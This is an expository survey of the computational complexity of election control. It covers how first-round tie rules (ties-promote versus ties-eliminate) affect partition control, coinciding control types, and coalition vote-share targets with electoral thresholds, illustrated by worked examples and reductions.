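A chair who exploits ties between rounds controls only how those ties are broken. In most research on *election control*, the chair changes who takes part by adding or removing candidates or voters, or by dividing them into groups. A fixed rule breaks any ties, and the problem definition must state that rule.

### Dividing an election into two rounds

In *control by partition of voters*, the chair divides the voters into two groups. Each group votes on all the candidates, and the groups' winners meet in a final in which everyone votes. The chair can instead divide the candidates into two groups. In *run-off partition*, each group has its own first round. In *partition of candidates*, only one group has a first round, and the other goes straight to the final.

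Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, compare two rules for first-round ties:

- *ties-promote* sends all the tied candidates to the final;
- *ties-eliminate* sends none of them.

In one result of their original 1992 work on control, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick instead required the chair to find a division that produced no first-round ties.

The final round can also end in a tie, so either rule can be combined with the co-winner or the sole-winner goal. In their paper on search and decision, Hemaspaandra and colleagues recommend ties-promote for the co-winner goal and ties-eliminate for the sole-winner goal, to handle ties the same way in both rounds. Researchers still usually study all four combinations.

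Under ties-eliminate, a chair can make the least popular candidate win. Suppose two voters in a plurality election vote a > b > p, two vote b > a > p and one votes p > a > b. The chair puts p's only supporter in one group and the other four voters in the other. Candidates a and b tie and drop out, so p is alone in the final. Under ties-promote, p cannot win however the chair divides the voters, because at least one of a and b always reaches the final.

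### Why plurality is easy when ties eliminate

For plurality with divided voters, *Anyone but Him* shows that the chair's problem is easy under ties-eliminate and NP-complete under ties-promote.

Let f(x) be the number of voters who put x first. Under ties-eliminate, p can reach the final only by winning one group alone. If p also wins or ties in the other group, or if that group is empty, then p already has the most first places overall and the chair has no need to divide the voters. That leaves two ways to succeed:

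- *A rival d wins the other group alone.* Then p must beat d in the final, and every other rival must have at most f(p) + f(d) − 2 first places. The chair can then leave each of them at least one vote behind p in one group and one vote behind d in the other.
- *Two rivals d and e tie in the other group.* Then p has no opponent in the final. If f(d) ≤ f(e), every rival must have at most f(p) + f(d) − 1 first places, because p's group can hold f(p) − 1 of that rival's voters and the other group can hold f(d).

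The chair only has to try each rival and each pair of rivals, which takes roughly m³ comparisons for m candidates. In the five-voter example, f(p) is 1 and both rivals have 2 first places, which equals the limit of 1 + 2 − 1. For the co-winner goal, the only change is that p may tie with d in the final.

### Why it is hard when ties promote

Under ties-promote, a group can send many candidates to the final, so the chair may have to choose among a huge number of sets of finalists. The hardness proof reduces from *hitting set*, the problem of deciding whether some k elements include at least one member of every set in a list.

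Take five elements s₁ to s₅, a single set {s₁, s₂}, and k = 1. Each element becomes a candidate, along with p and a strong rival r. There are 39 voters:

| Number of voters | Start of the ballot |
|---|---|
| 16 | r > p |
| 9 | p > r |
| 4 | s₁ > s₂ > r |
| 2 for each of the five elements s | s > p |

The result of the final depends on which elements reach it.

| Elements in the final | Votes for p | Votes for r | Winner |
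|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 20 | r |
| s₁ | 17 | 16 | p |
| s₃ | 17 | 20 | r |
| s₁ and s₂ | 15 | 16 | r |

Every element in the final takes two votes from p. The four voters for the set support r unless s₁ or s₂ is in the final. The chair therefore needs s₁ or s₂ in the final, but no other element. To get s₁ into the final, the chair puts one of p's voters and one of the voters for s₁ > p in a group of their own. There, p and s₁ tie 1–1 and both advance, while r wins the other group.

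In general, if j elements reach the final and u sets have no member there, p leads r by

1 + 2(k − j) − 2(k + 1)u.

The lead is positive exactly when every set has a member in the final and j is at most k. It is always odd, so p and r never tie, and the proof works for both the co-winner and the sole-winner goal. The proof also uses enough elements to ensure that r always reaches the final, so the chair cannot avoid a contest between p and r.

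Under ties-eliminate, no division elects p in the 39-voter election. The most promising plan is to make r and s₁ tie, which works only if no rival has more than 9 + 6 − 1 = 14 first places, but r has 16. Here the first-round tie rule affects whether p can be elected and how complex the problem is, but the treatment of ties in the final does not.

Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, consider a chair who wants the best division by some measure, such as making the groups as equal in size as possible. For plurality with divided voters and ties-promote, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP, whatever the measure. Such an algorithm would have to find a successful division whenever one exists, and deciding whether one exists is already NP-complete. They do give an approximation algorithm for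 a chair who wants to make p win a plurality election by deleting as few candidates as possible.

### When the first-round rule makes control impossible

Under approval voting, the first-round tie-handling rule can determine whether dividing the candidates helps the chair. A candidate's approvals do not depend on who else is running, so under ties-promote the candidates with the most approvals always reach the final and win it, and the chair cannot change the result.

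Under ties-eliminate, the chair can sometimes remove the leaders. Suppose one voter approves a, b and p, and another approves only a and b. The chair puts a and b in a first-round group, where they tie 2–2 and drop out, so p wins. In general, the chair can make p the sole winner exactly when p already is, or when at least two rivals share the highest number of approvals, which is easy to check.

Small differences in how ties count can also cause mistakes in algorithms. A chair may try to stop a candidate w from winning an approval election by dividing the voters into two groups. For w to lose in both, a rival in each group must at least tie with w under ties-eliminate, but must beat w under ties-promote. In March 2026, Hemaspaandra and colleagues corrected their ties-promote algorithm, which had wrongly reported some elections as impossible to control. In one such election, two voters approve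 a and w, three approve b and w, one approves only a, and one approves a and b. Although w leads with five approvals, the chair can group the first two voters with the one who approves only a. Then a beats w by 3–2 in that group and b beats w by 4–3 in the other. The old algorithm missed this division because it required some voter to approve b but neither a nor w.

### Control types with identical answers

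There are three ways to divide an election, two first-round rules, two goals, and a choice between making a candidate win and stopping one, which gives 24 types of control by partition. Together with 20 types that involve adding or deleting candidates or voters, they make up the 44 standard types. Some pairs of types *coincide*, meaning that for every voting rule and every election, the chair can succeed under both or under neither.

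Hemaspaandra and colleagues noticed that some control problems coincide when the chair divides the candidates to stop a candidate w from winning. Under either first-round tie-breaking rule, partition and run-off partition coincide in the co-winner version, where the chair must keep w from even sharing first place. Under ties-eliminate, they also coincide with the versions in which the chair only has to stop w from winning alone.

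We can prove the ties-eliminate result by showing that all four types depend on the same condition: there is a set D of candidates that includes w, and w is not the sole winner of an election among D.

- If such a set exists, the chair makes D a first-round group. Ties-eliminate removes w, who therefore neither wins nor ties in the final. The candidates outside D either form the other first-round group or go straight to the final.
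- Conversely, suppose some division stops w from winning alone. If w dropped out in the first round, D is w's group. If w reached the final, D is the set of finalists.

The condition does not mention how the chair divides the candidates or which goal applies, so all four types have the same answers.

A plurality election with two candidates and two voters shows why the argument depends on ties-eliminate. Suppose one voter prefers w to a and the other prefers a to w. Under ties-eliminate, the chair can put both candidates in one group, where the tie eliminates them. Under ties-promote, w always shares first place, so the chair can prevent w from being the sole winner but not from being a co-winner.

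*Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (Carleton, Chavrimootoo et al., 2022) checks all 322 pairs of control types that take the same input and finds that exactly seven coincide for every voting rule. Six are the pairs among the four ties-eliminate types, and the seventh pairs partition with run-off partition under ties-promote with the co-winner goal. Before anyone noticed these matches, researchers had been proving the same results twice. *Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (Carleton, Chavrimootoo et al., 2022) shows that if winners are easy to compute, a successful division for one type in a matching pair can be efficiently converted into a successful division for the other.

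Particular voting rules can have more coincidences. Carleton and colleagues found no more for plurality, 14 for approval voting and one for veto. In the veto case, a chair divides the voters under ties-eliminate to stop w. With at least three candidates, the chair can always succeed by picking two rivals, a and b, and putting everyone who vetoes b in one group. Nobody in that group vetoes a, and nobody in the other group vetoes b, so w cannot be the sole winner of either group. With only two candidates, the chair can keep all the voters together, which eliminates both candidates if they tie. The chair can therefore always achieve either both goals or neither.

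*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to seven more rules, including Copeland, Schulze and ranked pairs, and finds 64 new coincidences and 1,901 new differences. It also proves that making a candidate win never coincides with stopping that candidate from winning, because exactly one of the two aims succeeds when there is only one candidate and the chair can change nothing.

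For ten pairs, the two control problems coincide exactly when the voting rule is *weakly resolute*, meaning that it never returns more than one winner. If a rule can return a tie, the answers for the two goals can differ even when the chair can't add or delete anyone. A fixed tie-breaking order removes this difference by always leaving one winner.

### Schulze and ranked pairs

*Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed order to break ties between pairwise contests under ranked pairs, because parallel-universes tie-breaking would make it hard even to decide whether a given candidate wins.

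For Schulze voting, Maushagen and colleagues give an efficient method for deciding whether deleting a limited number of candidates can stop w from being a co-winner. Researchers don't yet know whether an efficient method exists when the goal is to stop w from winning alone.

Maushagen and colleagues also correct an earlier proof by Menton and Singh that it is hard to make candidate p a Schulze winner by deleting candidates. The original reduction turned a satisfiable formula with two clauses into an election that p could not win. The corrected reduction works for the co-winner goal, and they extend the result to the sole-winner goal.

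### A target share instead of a winner

In many parliamentary elections, no party expects to govern alone, so someone trying to influence the result may care about a coalition's combined share of the vote. In *Coalition Tactics*, Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study this problem for elections in which each voter supports one party. The coalition succeeds if its share meets or exceeds a target. They use vote shares as a simplified measure of parliamentary power and do not model how votes become seats.

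A target of "at least half" the votes has the same effect as breaking a tie in the coalition's favour. With ten votes, the coalition needs only five, a tie with the opposition, but it would need six if the target were "more than half". With eleven votes, it needs six under either target, because an exact half is impossible.

Many countries also have an *electoral threshold*, a minimum share of the vote that a party needs to enter parliament. Votes for parties below the threshold do not count towards the shares. Barr and colleagues admit any party with at least the threshold share, which is their model's second convention for exact equality.

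Suppose two voters support the coalition and three support an opposition party. A party needs at least 40% of the votes to enter parliament, and the coalition wants at least half of the votes that count. It has only 40%. If a new opposition party takes one vote from the old one, the new party falls below the threshold and its vote no longer counts. The coalition then has two of the four remaining votes, which meets its target. It would fail if it needed more than half. If parties needed more than 40% to enter parliament, neither of the parties with two votes would get in.

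A party in the coalition may have its own target. In an example from the paper, parties p, c and d form the coalition, and x and y form the opposition. The threshold is 15% of 75 votes, so a party needs at least 12 to meet it. The coalition wants at least half of the votes that count, and p wants at least half of the coalition's share. The person influencing the election can remove one party, whose voters then support their next choice.

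| Party removed | Votes for p, c, d, x and y | Coalition's share | p's share of the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 10, 0, 25, 20 | 31% | 100% |
| x | 25, 30, 0, –, 20 | 73% | 45% |
| y | 20, 10, 20, 25, – | 62% | 50% |
| c | 20, –, 0, 35, 20 | 27% | 100% |
| d | 20, 10, –, 25, 20 | 31% | 100% |

Removing y is the only removal that meets both targets, and it gives p exactly half of the coalition's votes. If p needed more than half, no removal would meet both targets.

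### How a threshold makes the problem hard

Barr and colleagues consider bribing voters to change their rankings, as well as adding or deleting voters or parties. For a coalition with no target for an individual party, they find:

| Action | No threshold | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bribing voters, with one price for any change to a voter's ballot | Easy | Easy |
| Bribing voters, with a price that depends on which parties move or how far | Easy | NP-hard |
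| Adding or deleting voters | Easy | Easy |
| Deleting coalition parties or adding opposition parties | Never helps | NP-hard |
| Adding coalition parties or deleting opposition parties | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The hard cases that involve parties probably stay hard even if only a few parties can be added or deleted. Barr and colleagues give evidence that the running time must grow steeply with that number. If one coalition party also has its own target, the two actions that never help without a threshold can become useful, and choosing the right parties is then hard.

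Without an electoral threshold, it makes no difference which coalition party a bribed voter supports. The briber can find the cheapest way to win over each voter and then buy the cheapest votes. With a threshold, votes for a party that fails to enter parliament are wasted, so the briber also has to choose which coalition parties to concentrate votes on.

The hardness proof uses a version of exact cover in which every set has four objects and every object is in three sets. Each set becomes a coalition party, and each object becomes two voters who support the same opposition party. One voter is too expensive to bribe, and the other can be bribed to support any of the three parties whose sets contain the object. The threshold is four votes and the target is half.

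With z objects, there are 2z voters, and the briber can win over at most z of them. Reaching half therefore requires all z of these votes to count. A coalition party can attract only the four voters for its own objects, and it enters parliament only if it wins all four. The parties that enter must then form an exact cover.

### Whether the proofs need exact equality

In this proof, a successful coalition gets exactly half the votes, and each of its parties in parliament has exactly the threshold number. The other hardness proofs by Barr and colleagues also meet a target exactly. If the coalition needed more than half, the answer in the bribery proof would be no for every list of sets. Doubling every vote, as in the veto reduction, would not help, because it leaves vote shares unchanged.

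The target share is part of the input, so we can adapt a proof for "at least" to "more than" by lowering the target. The proof for deleting opposition parties reduces from clique. Each vertex becomes an opposition party, and each edge becomes a voter who ranks the edge's two endpoints in the top two places and the coalition's only party third. Suppose the graph has a triangle and one extra edge, and the chair can delete three parties. Deleting the triangle's vertices gives the coalition three of the four votes, which exactly meets the proof's target of "at least 75%". "More than 75%" would be impossible, but "more than 50%" gives the same answers as the original target because the coalition's share is always a multiple of 25%.

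The same adjustment works in general. If the target is the fraction r/s and the election has at most n votes, any share below the target falls short by at least 1/(sn), so "at least r/s" is equivalent to "more than r/s − 1/(2sn)". Similarly, we can convert a "more than" target to an "at least" target by raising it slightly. The electoral threshold and a party's own target can be adjusted in the same way. The choice between "at least" and "more than" can therefore change the answer for a particular election, but not whether these problems are easy or hard.

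This assumes that the target can vary. If the law fixes it at more than half, we can repair the bribery proof by adding votes that the briber cannot afford to change, four for a new coalition party and three for the opposition party. The threshold stays at four votes. The coalition then wins z + 4 to z + 3 if an exact cover exists, and can at best tie otherwise.
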